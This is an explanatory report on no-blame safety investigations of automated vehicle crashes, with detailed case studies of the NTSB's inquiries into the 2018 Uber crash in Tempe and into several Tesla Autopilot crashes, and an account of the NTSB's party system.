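# Independent safety investigation of automated vehicle crashes: learning lessons without assigning blame

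## What a safety investigation is and who else investigates a crash

A safety investigation is an inquiry into why an accident happened and how to prevent the next one. Investigators do not decide who was at fault or who should pay. They also look at near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Aviation, shipping and railways have had such investigations for decades. Police and insurers handle most road crashes, one at a time, and many crashes get no real investigation. Governments have begun to ask whether that is good enough for vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all the driving for at least part of a trip. An ADS differs from driver assistance, such as automatic lane keeping, which a human must supervise.

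The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), founded in 1967, investigates aviation, road, rail, marine and pipeline accidents. It publishes a "probable cause", which formally states what caused an accident and what contributed to it. It also issues safety recommendations, which are published requests for a named body, such as a manufacturer or a state government, to make a specific change, though the recipient may refuse. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal vehicle safety regulator, and it can investigate defects, seek recalls and impose penalties. The NTSB does not investigate most road crashes. According to its publication *The Investigative Process*, the board handles about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year and about 60 accidents in all other modes combined.

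### One crash, five inquiries

Suppose a robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat turns left at a city junction after dark, brakes late and hits a cyclist, breaking her leg. A passenger in the back sees part of the crash. Half a minute earlier, the car had sent a query about a row of traffic cones to a remote assistance worker. Remote assistance staff respond to queries from driverless vehicles or advise them from a distance, but do not steer them.

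The police arrive first and investigate whether anyone committed an offence, which a court must find proved beyond reasonable doubt to convict. They can close the road, seize the car and question suspects. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Arnold and Perren, 2022), a study by the research firm TRL for Britain's transport department, describes how forensic specialists there investigate a serious collision. They scan the scene with lasers, examine the vehicle for defects and work out speeds from tyre marks and video. Police and prosecutors then decide whether the evidence supports a charge. The police do not publish the final report. If there is no driver to charge, they may have little left to do unless they suspect a cyclist, another motorist or someone at the company behind the vehicle.

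The vehicle regulator, NHTSA, is less interested in this one cyclist than in every other car running the same software. It tests whether a defect presents an "unreasonable risk to safety", and its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* describes staff weighing how often a possible defect might occur and how badly it might hurt someone. The test concerns future risk and doesn't require finding anyone at fault. OpenJurist's *49 USC 30166* sets out the agency's power to order anyone to file reports or answer specific questions. An investigation usually starts with a "preliminary evaluation" and moves to an "engineering analysis" if a recall looks likely. The law firm Sidley, in *Open for Business*, counted 17 preliminary evaluations and four engineering analyses among the investigations that NHTSA opened between March and November 2025. Manufacturers start many recalls themselves.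 Others follow an investigation, and NHTSA obtains some through the courts.

Companies must report certain ADS crashes to NHTSA under a standing order, and the public can see part of what they report. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one such account from October 2026. The robotaxi company Waymo told the agency that a pickup truck's trailer had struck one of its stationary cars in Atlanta and that a passenger had gone to hospital. The published version leaves out the day and the street names.

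Lawyers and insurers investigate next, to work out who owes the cyclist damages and how much. A civil court decides what is more likely than not, a much lower standard of proof than in a criminal court. The cyclist's lawyers can ask the court to make the company hand over documents and can question its staff under oath, so a determined claimant may learn a great deal. But most claims settle, often on confidential terms, and then what the lawyers found stays in their files. Nobody investigates small collisions that thoroughly. Arnold and Perren found that insurers mostly check whether such a claim is valid or fraudulent.

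By this time the company has probably been at work for days. It has the logs, it employs the people who wrote the software, and it doesn't have to meet a standard of proof, so an engineer who only suspects a weakness can change the code. It can also retrain or dismiss the remote assistance worker. No other inquiry is as quick or as well informed. But the company has no power over the city's traffic signals or the cyclist's phone, and it chooses what to publish beyond the reports that regulators demand. Its engineers want to find out what failed, but its lawyers are concerned with how much the failure will cost. Arnold and Perren expected that in Britain the manufacturer would do most of the work to find the causes, even when the regulator led the inquiry, because the regulator would have no means of collecting evidence at the scene.

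A safety investigator asks why the crash happened and what would stop it happening again, at this company or any other. Because no court tests the answer, the investigator can report a cause that is only probable. In its report on a fatal 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), the NTSB attributed the driver's lack of response partly to distraction "likely from a cell phone game application". That finding could help a phone maker decide whether to lock games while a car is moving, though "likely" would be of little use to a prosecutor. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, and it publishes both the facts it gathered and its final report. It then makes recommendations but imposes no penalty. Federal law also bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil suit for damages arising from the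 accident. The board aims to finish in 12 to 24 months, by which point the company may have replaced the software many times.

Each of these inquiries is needed even when the others take place. The secretariat of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, accepted this in *Independence of the Investigation* (2008), a short paper arguing that safety investigations must stay separate from proceedings about blame. If a transport disaster turns out to be a crime, the NTSB hands the lead to the police or the FBI. Britain is planning a firmer boundary between its new "statutory inspectors", who will investigate automated vehicle incidents without blame, and its "in-use regulator", which will monitor self-driving vehicles on the road and can impose sanctions. In *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), the Department for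 Transport proposed a data firewall that would prevent the regulator from obtaining the inspectors' evidence. The inspectors, who cannot punish anyone, could still take data that the regulator already held, so that companies would not be asked for it twice.

### Where the no-blame rule comes from

The rule developed in aviation. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, obliges a country to hold an inquiry into certain accidents to foreign aircraft on its territory. ICAO's council adopted detailed rules for these inquiries in 1951 as Annex 13 to the convention, but the annex did not state the purpose of an investigation until it was amended in December 1975. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2020) gives the "sole objective" as the prevention of accidents and incidents, and adds, "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." The 2024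 edition keeps the rule. In 1994 ICAO added a recommendation that countries keep court and disciplinary proceedings apart from the safety investigation, and after the secretariat's 2008 paper it turned that recommendation into a standard. Countries must either follow a standard or formally declare that they do not.

Marine and rail investigators work on the same basis. The Department for Transport names Annex 13 and the International Maritime Organization's casualty code as the basis for its air, marine and rail accident investigation branches. An honest account of a collision sometimes makes somebody look bad, and the marine rules allow for this more openly. Under *The Merchant Shipping (Accident Reporting and Investigation) Regulations 2012*, an investigation must not apportion blame "except so far as is necessary to achieve its objective".

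The rule is meant to keep people willing to talk to investigators. The remote assistance worker, for example, may have answered the query about the cones without looking at the camera view, because her screen showed six cars at once and she had ten seconds for each. If her statement can reach a prosecutor or the cyclist's lawyer, her own lawyer will tell her to keep quiet, and the investigators will never hear about the six cars. An engineer who had warned colleagues about left turns at night, or a company deciding whether to volunteer an awkward test result, has the same reason to stay silent. Annex 13 therefore restricts the use of certain records for anything but safety investigation. These include witness statements, cockpit voice recordings, medical details, the investigators' own opinions and the draft report. According to a note in the annex, people may stop disclosing such material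 if it gets out when safety does not require it.

A national authority may still release the records if it decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this investigation and later ones. The note is also a prediction about how people will behave, and ICAO offers no data to support it. A robotaxi's log contains the same data whether or not a prosecutor might read it, so for a crash with no driver, the case for not assigning blame depends on whether remote staff, engineers and managers will speak openly, and on how readily the company helps outsiders to understand its data.

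Annex 13 defines causes as actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident, and adds that identifying them does not imply fault or liability. It counts anything as a "contributing factor" if its absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. In the cyclist's crash, these might include late braking by the software, a crowded screen in the remote assistance office, a broken street lamp and a tree that hid part of the junction. The tree cannot be at fault, but cutting it back might be the cheapest way to prevent another crash. The company could also be at fault for something that did not contribute to the crash. If it had let a permit lapse the week before, it would have broken the law, but the cyclist would have broken her leg even if the permit had been valid.

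"No blame" and "just culture" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. No blame is a rule that the inquiry's investigators do not apportion blame to anybody. Just culture concerns how employers and authorities treat people, who are not punished for honest errors they report but remain answerable for recklessness and deliberate harm. If the remote assistance worker misread a crowded screen and said so, a company with a just culture would fix the screen and keep her on. If she was drunk, the company could dismiss her and the police might investigate. The safety report would record either fact as a cause, without recommending punishment. The Department for Transport wants no-blame inspectors for automated vehicles and a just culture with open reporting. Just culture is harder to legislate for, because someone other than the safety investigator has to decide where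 an honest error ends and recklessness begins.

### The stages of an investigation

The Department for Transport expects its inspectors to work through five stages: securing the scene, gathering evidence, taking statements, analysing the evidence, and developing and implementing recommendations. The NTSB follows much the same process but first decides whether to investigate. The stages overlap, and investigators often go back for more evidence because of something they find in the analysis.

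Securing the scene means protecting evidence that will soon disappear. Tyre marks fade, witnesses go home, and pressure to reopen a main road starts almost at once. In the robotaxi crash, investigators also protect the data in the car's onboard storage, which new data may overwrite, and the copies on the company's servers. They then collect signal timings, video from nearby shops, the recording of the remote assistance session and the company's records of how it tested left turns. They interview the cyclist, the passenger and the remote worker, and later the engineers and managers.

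The NTSB does much of its investigative work through its "party system", in which companies and agencies with relevant expertise help gather facts under the board's rules. NTSB's *The Party System* bars lawyers and anyone else in a litigation role from taking part. The parties check the factual reports for accuracy but have no role in the analysis or writing. They may submit their own proposed findings, which go on the public record. The board members then debate the final report in an open meeting.

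A safety inquiry differs from a police inquiry in how it analyses a crash. A detective can stop after finding someone who broke the law. Arnold and Perren recommend that safety investigators start with a grid that the physician William Haddon devised for injuries, which sets three periods (before, during and after the event) against four kinds of factor (human, vehicle, physical surroundings, and social or economic conditions). Investigators have to consider every box, including routine matters such as how long the ambulance took. Arnold and Perren also favour AcciMap, a diagram that runs from the road and the vehicle at the bottom, through engineers and company managers, up to regulators and international standards bodies, with lines showing how decisions at one level shaped events at another. In the cyclist's case, one line might run from the crowded screen to a staffing budget, and from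 there to a regulator that never set a limit on how many cars one person may assist.

The NTSB bases its recommendations on the map and addresses each one to a named recipient who could make the change. Its staff then keep in touch with the recipients and press them to act, sometimes for years.

### What is different about an automated driving system

A flaw in an ADS is present in every vehicle that runs the same version, and each will probably repeat the mistake in the same conditions. By comparison, a human driver's misjudged left turn tells investigators little about other drivers. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a single software inquiry covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles over violations of school bus safety rules. Shared software makes one well-chosen investigation more valuable. It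 is also a reason to examine near misses closely, because a harmless error in one car is evidence about thousands of future journeys.

The decisive evidence in an ADS crash is also in an unusual place, the developer's own logs. Nearly all new American cars carry an event data recorder, which stores speed, braking and similar readings from the last seconds before a crash. The federal rule on these recorders requires only 15 items of data, and in the driver-assistance crashes behind its 2020 report, the NTSB found nothing on them about whether the automation was switched on. Investigators of an ADS crash need far more: what the sensors detected, how the software classified a cyclist ahead, where it predicted she would go and when it decided to brake. The developer's logs hold this information, generally in the developer's own format. The NTSB concluded that independent assessment requires a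 standard set of data that investigators can retrieve themselves.

Few crash investigators have the skills to read the logs. They are trained to analyse friction, momentum and vehicle damage, and Arnold and Perren doubted that they could interpret some automated driving system (ADS) sensor data without specialist help. Arnold and Perren suggested that investigators compare the positions and paths of objects recorded by the system with evidence from the scene, witnesses and street cameras. Investigators would also check whether the car was inside its "operational design domain", the roads, weather and other conditions it was designed for. The people best able to help usually work for the developer. Without their help, investigators may not understand the evidence, but accepting it makes them depend on the company under investigation.

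A conventional car's behaviour rarely changes once regulators have approved the model, whereas the developer of an ADS can change how a whole fleet drives overnight with a software update. An update can protect other cyclists, but it can also make a crash harder to investigate, because the developer may have corrected the fault, or moved it somewhere else, before an outsider has seen it. The update may also fail to fix the problem. In the school bus case, The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports the agency's account that most of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said its corrective software was fully deployed. Investigators may therefore have to test both the version that failed and the one that replaced it. On the first night, they should secure the bicycle and the software, maps and settings that were running at the moment of impact.

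## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018: what the NTSB found and what the courts decided

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 equipped with Uber's experimental automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Hers was the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle. Rafaela Vasquez, a "vehicle operator" employed by Uber, was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

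The NTSB investigation took 20 months, and the criminal case took more than five years. Both drew on much of the same evidence, including phone records obtained by the Tempe police. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), made six recommendations to four organisations. In the criminal case, Vasquez was sentenced to probation, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

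The road was dry and the street lights were on. The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times. Herzberg was crossing 380 feet (116 metres) south of the nearest crosswalk, from a wide median where the city had laid bricks in an X that looked like a footpath. Signs on the same median told pedestrians not to cross.

### The last six seconds

Uber's car used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report that staff from Uber and Volvo helped to compile, describes how the software handled the objects it detected. The software classed each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from the goal it assigned to that class and from the object's tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had previously detected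 it. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other", so it treated the object as stationary.

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the tracking history and started again as if the object had just appeared. It did this repeatedly with Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
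|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
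| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 4.2 seconds before impact, the software changed the pedestrian's classification from "other" to a vehicle. With no earlier positions to work from, it could not detect that she was moving. By 3.9 seconds, the classification had held long enough to give her a short history, but the software combined this with the goal it assigned to vehicles and predicted that she would travel up the left lane, parallel to the car, when she was walking across it. The next change of classification erased that history. The sensors had tracked her for more than four seconds, and the positions they recorded showed her walking across the road, but the software never used them together.

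The system never classified her as a pedestrian either. If it had done so consistently, it might have predicted from her movement that she would cross, even though Uber had not included jaywalking among the goals it could assign to pedestrians. Uber knew that people jaywalked. Its operators routinely encountered jaywalkers on test drives, and their training included a closed course where motorised dummies represented pedestrians, some of them jaywalking.

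At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software calculated that Herzberg was partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round her to the right. Three tenths of a second later she had walked too far for that to work, and the software detected an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than a set rate. In an emergency the software began what Uber called "action suppression", in which it held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and searched for another path, or until the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently.

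The one-second period ended 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the software to brake at that point if braking within the company's limits could still prevent a collision, but not to brake hard just to make one less severe. Braking within those limits could no longer prevent this collision, so the software sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact. The car had slowed slightly before impact only because its route turned right at the next junction.

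### Stopping distance

A car braking at a constant rate needs a distance equal to its speed squared, divided by twice the braking rate. When the system first detected Herzberg, the Volvo was about 107 metres from her and travelling at 44.3 mph, or 19.8 metres a second. At 7 metres per second squared, the hardest braking Uber allowed the software, it would have stopped in 28 metres. Uber also required braking to build up gradually, which raises the stopping distance to about 41 metres and still leaves more than 60 metres to spare.

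When the software detected the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres a second) and, based on the logged speeds, was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed 27 metres to stop. The Tempe police determined that the car could brake at 0.92 g there, or about 9 metres per second squared, enough to stop in 21 metres. Full braking might just have stopped the car in time if it had taken effect instantly, but Uber's limit did not allow braking that hard.

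Removing the one-second delay alone would have made only a modest difference. Uber limited how quickly braking could build up to 5 metres per second cubed, so the software would have needed more than a second to reach maximum braking, and the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 mph or more. Uber raised that limit to 20 metres per second cubed after the crash. By the same rough arithmetic, the higher limit with no delay would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. The software lost far more time reclassifying her, which took 4.4 seconds.

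An attentive driver would have had time to stop. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from the point of collision, when Herzberg had just entered the left lane. The NTSB calculated that a driver who began braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend would have stopped before reaching her. That figure is cautious because it subtracts the full 2.1 seconds of braking from the time to impact, as if the car would not have slowed while braking. Calculated by distance, the driver had about two and a half seconds to begin braking.

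### Why nobody was watching the road

Investigators reviewed footage from a camera pointed at the driver's seat and found that Vasquez had looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Her longest glance, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier, lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up with about a second left. Streaming records showed a television programme playing on her account from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. She told investigators she had been using the tablet Uber had mounted in the car for logging events, but its data showed she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

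Vasquez had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode and had won a company award for her performance. The NTSB attributed her distraction to "automation complacency", the tendency of people to supervise a machine less carefully the more reliably it works. Researchers have found the effect in air traffic control and in simulated industrial plants, and the NTSB had found it in a ship's grounding. The board also called the 26.5-second glance a clear example of deliberate distraction. The two explanations are compatible, because Vasquez chose to look away even though it was predictable that some people in her job would.

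Uber had reason to predict that operators would use their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. But managers rarely watched the recordings of operators unless somebody had reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's. Until the autumn of 2017 each car had carried a second employee, who logged events on a laptop. Uber then installed tablets and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators. Without the second employee, nobody else in the car could watch the road or object to phone use, and the operator had to look away from the road to log anything.

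Volvo had fitted the XC90 with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and brake for them, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the brake module had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both issued them. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car missed her in 17 of them, because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

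Volvo had an interest in that result, and its model assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The model also tested the system near its limit, because the pedestrian function worked only up to 43 mph. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, drove a standard XC90 at a dummy pushing a bicycle on a closed course, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo which system should take priority. The companies had therefore solved the real technical obstacles by the time testing resumed nine months later.

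The NTSB traced these decisions to the way Uber ran its Advanced Technologies Group, the division developing the ADS. The group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, without a background in safety management. The group therefore lacked a safety management system, common in aviation, under which a company sets safety policy, assesses risks before making changes, checks that its precautions work and trains its staff in them. Such a system should have prompted somebody to ask what would still protect a pedestrian once Uber had turned off Volvo's automatic braking, delayed its own and removed the second operator.

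The NTSB used evidence about Uber that was unrelated to the cause of the crash. For example, Uber's policy required drug tests before employment and after a crash, but nobody tested Vasquez either time, even though her supervisor came to the scene. The NTSB ruled out impairment as a factor but treated the missing tests as evidence of how well Uber followed its own rules.

Arizona required almost nothing of companies testing automated vehicles. A 2015 executive order allowed the vehicles on public roads without an application. A second order, issued on 1 March 2018, required a written statement from companies testing with nobody in the car. Uber always had someone inside, so it filed nothing. California required a permit, and 62 developers held one for testing with an operator by January 2019. The federal regulator, NHTSA, invited developers to publish safety self-assessments but did not evaluate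 them. Sixteen developers had published one by the time of the NTSB's report.

### Probable cause, recommendations and results

The board adopted its report on 19 November 2019. It determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the ADS "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against operator complacency as contributing factors, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

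That list does not include NHTSA, though board members criticized the agency. The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019) quoted Jennifer Homendy, then a board member, accusing NHTSA at the public meeting of having "put technology advancement here before saving lives". Ensar Becic, who led the work on the car's automation, said some of the self-assessments "read like marketing brochures".

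Two of the six recommendations went to NHTSA. The NTSB asked the agency to make self-assessments compulsory for anyone testing an ADS on public roads, and to evaluate them, including the plans for keeping operators attentive. The NTSB (2019) sent both recommendations on 11 December and asked for a reply within 90 days. NHTSA (2020) replied formally on 6 March. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, a research organisation in Washington, the law requires only a written reply, and many refusals are due to cost, since federal agencies have to weigh the costs and benefits of a safety rule and the NTSB does not.

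The NTSB (2021) repeated this argument when NHTSA consulted on a safety framework for automated driving. On its web page *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, the board still describes the self-assessments as voluntary and unevaluated, and says there are no federal risk management requirements for testing on public roads.

The board asked Arizona to require an application from every developer, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have a group of experts review each application before granting a permit. Twenty months after Herzberg's death, the state had not changed its rules for tests with an operator on board, so another company could have tested there just as Uber had. In a fifth recommendation, the board asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state licensing officials, to tell every state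 about the crash and encourage them to adopt the process proposed for Arizona. The NTSB later attached to its comments on automated trucks a list of automated vehicle recommendations that still needed action from the Department of Transportation and others.

The last recommendation asked Uber to finish setting up its safety management system, and the company expected this to take until 2024. Another developer has since bought Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. According to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the board closed the recommendation on 26 April 2024.

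More changed during the investigation. Investigators told Uber about problems as they found them. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, 11 months before the final report, it had put a second person back in the car, turned on Volvo's emergency braking and dropped the one-second delay. The software now kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would jaywalk. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

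Uber reran the sensor data from the crash with its new software and reported that the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber ran this test itself on a crash it already knew about, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would have responded to a different pedestrian. The NTSB's investigation also did not prompt all of the changes. Uber had commissioned an outside review and conducted its own, and the NTSB noted that Uber had planned some changes before the crash.

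Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, published guidance on testing in July 2018. State officials told investigators that the crash and Uber's testing methods had significantly influenced the guidance. Tempe replaced the brick path on the median with rocks and made the warning signs visible from both sides.

### The criminal case

The Maricopa County Attorney's Office, whose jurisdiction includes Tempe, had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest (Jones Day, 2019). Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, wrote on 4 March that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her one-page letter gives no reasons. She returned the question of other charges to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of the crash video, because she thought it probably did not show what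 a person in the driver's seat would have seen. NTSB investigators who visited the site at night also found that visibility was much better than the video suggested.

Polk's decision came eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety culture. The findings might not have changed it, since a company can manage risk badly without committing a crime. But because she did not explain it, nobody outside her office could tell whether she thought the evidence was too weak or the law did not suit the case.

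In August 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and she pleaded not guilty. County attorney Allister Adel presented it as a case about driving, saying in a statement, "Distracted driving is an issue of great importance in our community" (KTAR, *Woman indicted in Tempe self-driving Uber accident that killed pedestrian*).

The defence objected to that comparison. In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, Kratter and Morrison asked the court to send the case back to a grand jury. They argued that prosecutors should have compared Vasquez with a reasonable person supervising an automated car, but had let the jurors compare her with an ordinary driver. They also accused prosecutors of withholding important NTSB findings from the jurors, and the police of relying too heavily on Uber for their investigation. Kratter and Morrison were defending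 a client, and in places they stretched the NTSB's conclusions. For example, they wrote that the board attributed Vasquez's inattention to Uber's "negligence", but the board did not make that legal judgement.

The lawyers were right that the NTSB uses "probable cause" differently from criminal law, where it means having enough evidence to justify a charge.

The case ended without a trial on 28 July 2023, when Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) reports that the offence was an "undesignated felony", which the court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Vasquez's lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison,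 argued that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee, and asked for six months of unsupervised probation.

### Cause and blame

Vasquez pleaded guilty to a criminal offence, and a judge sentenced her. The NTSB had no power to decide criminal guilt, so its report will not satisfy people who think a death like Herzberg's calls for more than safety recommendations.

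The criminal case explained very little about the crash and produced no public finding on why the software misidentified Herzberg, why Volvo's brakes were off or why Vasquez was alone in the car. According to the defence motion, Uber settled with Herzberg's family ten days after the crash, so the family's lawyers never got to question the company in court about any of this. Without the NTSB, most of what the public knows about Uber's part in the crash would probably have stayed inside the company.

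Neither the NTSB nor the courts fully tested the evidence about the phone. The NTSB concluded, with good grounds, that Vasquez was looking at her personal phone. The streaming records covered the whole trip, and before setting off she had placed a phone at the bottom of the console, where the camera later showed her looking. But the phone was out of the camera's view. According to her lawyers, as NHPR reported, the programme was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and she was looking at a work messaging app on a company phone on her knee. But she had told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse and the company phone was on the seat. Because of the plea, there was no trial in which both sides could question witnesses about this. A trial might also have shown whether Uber expected its operators to read messages while supervising a moving car.

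The NTSB's probable cause statement reads as blame. It begins with one person's "failure" and the reason for it, and most readers will take the factors listed after that as secondary. DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reported the board's finding on the "main cause" alongside the charge, as though one supported the other.

The board's evidence would also have supported a different order. Vasquez would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe if she had been watching, and the Volvo simulations suggest that the emergency braking Uber had turned off would have done the same. The probable cause statement does not mention that braking system. The board could have named as the cause Uber's decision to test unfinished software with one poorly supervised person as the last protection, and listed Vasquez's distraction as the way that protection failed. That version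 would have given readers a different idea of who was responsible.

In the board's defence, its recommendations have a different focus from its headline. In all six, the board asks organisations to change how they plan, supervise or approve tests. None concerns Vasquez, and none is simply a call for operators to pay more attention. Bruce Landsberg, then the board's vice chairman, was less restrained in a separate statement, in which he criticised Uber and NHTSA but also wrote that everyone has some responsibility for their own safety. He acknowledged that some readers might see his comments on Herzberg as "victim-blaming".

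The bar on using NTSB reports in civil suits did not protect Vasquez, because her case was criminal. Her lawyers attached the report to their motion because so much of it helped her. But nine months before the indictment, the board had also published her account of the crash alongside the tablet data that contradicted it. That gives future test operators in her position a reason to tell investigators less.

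## The Tesla Autopilot crashes: dependence on the company's data and on others to act

Between 2016 and 2019, Tesla's Autopilot was a driver assistance system, not an automated driving system (ADS). It steered within a lane and kept a set distance from the car ahead, but the driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Drivers died while using it in Williston, Florida, in 2016; Mountain View, California, in 2018; and Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019.

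The NTSB investigated all three crashes. It needed Tesla's help to understand the evidence, and it could not make Tesla or NHTSA act on what it found. It would have faced much the same difficulties with a driverless car.

### The three crashes

On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown's Model S was travelling at 74 mph near Williston when a truck crossed the highway in front of it. Neither Brown nor the car braked, and the car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof. In a very similar crash at Delray Beach on 1 March 2019, a truck pulled out of a farm driveway without stopping, and a Model 3 hit its trailer at 68 mph in a 55 mph zone. Tesla had designed Autopilot's steering for highways without cross-traffic, but more than 34 side roads and driveways joined the Delray Beach highway within five miles, as the NTSB noted in its Mountain View report.

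On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, was driving his Model X to work through Mountain View. At one junction an exit lane splits off to the left, leaving a widening triangle of empty road that ends at a concrete barrier. The painted lines along one side of the triangle had faded. About six seconds before impact, Autopilot steered left into the triangle. Two seconds later it stopped detecting a car ahead and began accelerating towards the 75 mph Huang had set. The car hit the barrier at 71 mph without having given a collision warning, and Huang had not braked or steered away.

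Four days earlier, Huang had texted a friend that Autopilot had almost made him hit the median there "again this morning". Investigators checked 15 days of his morning drives in the car's log and found two occasions when Autopilot had steered left, apparently at the same place, and Huang had corrected it within two seconds. The log held no location data, so they had to infer his location from his routine. Logs from his work phone showed that a game was open when he crashed, and that he had played it at about the same time every morning that week.

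Investigators also looked at the barrier. A collapsible metal cushion should have absorbed much of the impact, but another driver had crushed it 11 days earlier. That driver hit it at more than 75 mph and survived. The highway patrol did not report the damage. The state's road department took eight days to notice it and still had not replaced the cushion when Huang crashed. The NTSB concluded that he would most likely have lived if the department had repaired the cushion in time. In August 2019, six months before its final report, the NTSB asked California to guarantee prompt repairs, and the state had made substantial changes by December. Police investigating Huang's driving would have had little reason to examine the state's repair schedule.

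In its statement of probable cause, the board listed Autopilot's steering first, then Huang's distraction and overreliance on the system. It named Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. Its statement on the Tempe crash had begun with the operator's failure to watch the road.

### How the party system works

The NTSB has about 400 employees, too few to cover every technology in every form of transport. It therefore uses the party system to borrow experts from the organisations involved in an accident.

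The lead investigator decides which organisations to invite to take part in the investigation. Under its procedural rules, the NTSB (2022) can accept only organisations whose staff, products or activities were involved in the crash and which can supply qualified technical people. No organisation, including NHTSA, has a right to take part in a road investigation. For the Mountain View crash, the board chose Tesla, the California Department of Transportation and the California Highway Patrol.

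Each company's representative then signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, agreeing to follow the investigators' directions and to withhold nothing relevant. Representatives certify that they are not there to prepare for a lawsuit, and promise that their company will not later claim legal privilege in a civil case over anything it received through the investigation. If the company reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it must tell the NTSB and share the findings.

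The representatives join working groups, each led by an NTSB investigator. Group members sign a shared set of field notes and can write their objections beside anything they dispute. The leader drafts a factual report and asks the members to comment, but does not need their agreement. Only NTSB staff then write the analysis.

Until the board adopts its final report, a party may not comment publicly on the cause or release investigative information without approval. The NTSB wants the investigation to "speak with one voice", and may itself brief the press on verified facts. A company may still share information with its own staff who need it to fix a safety problem, as long as it tells the lead investigator before making the change.

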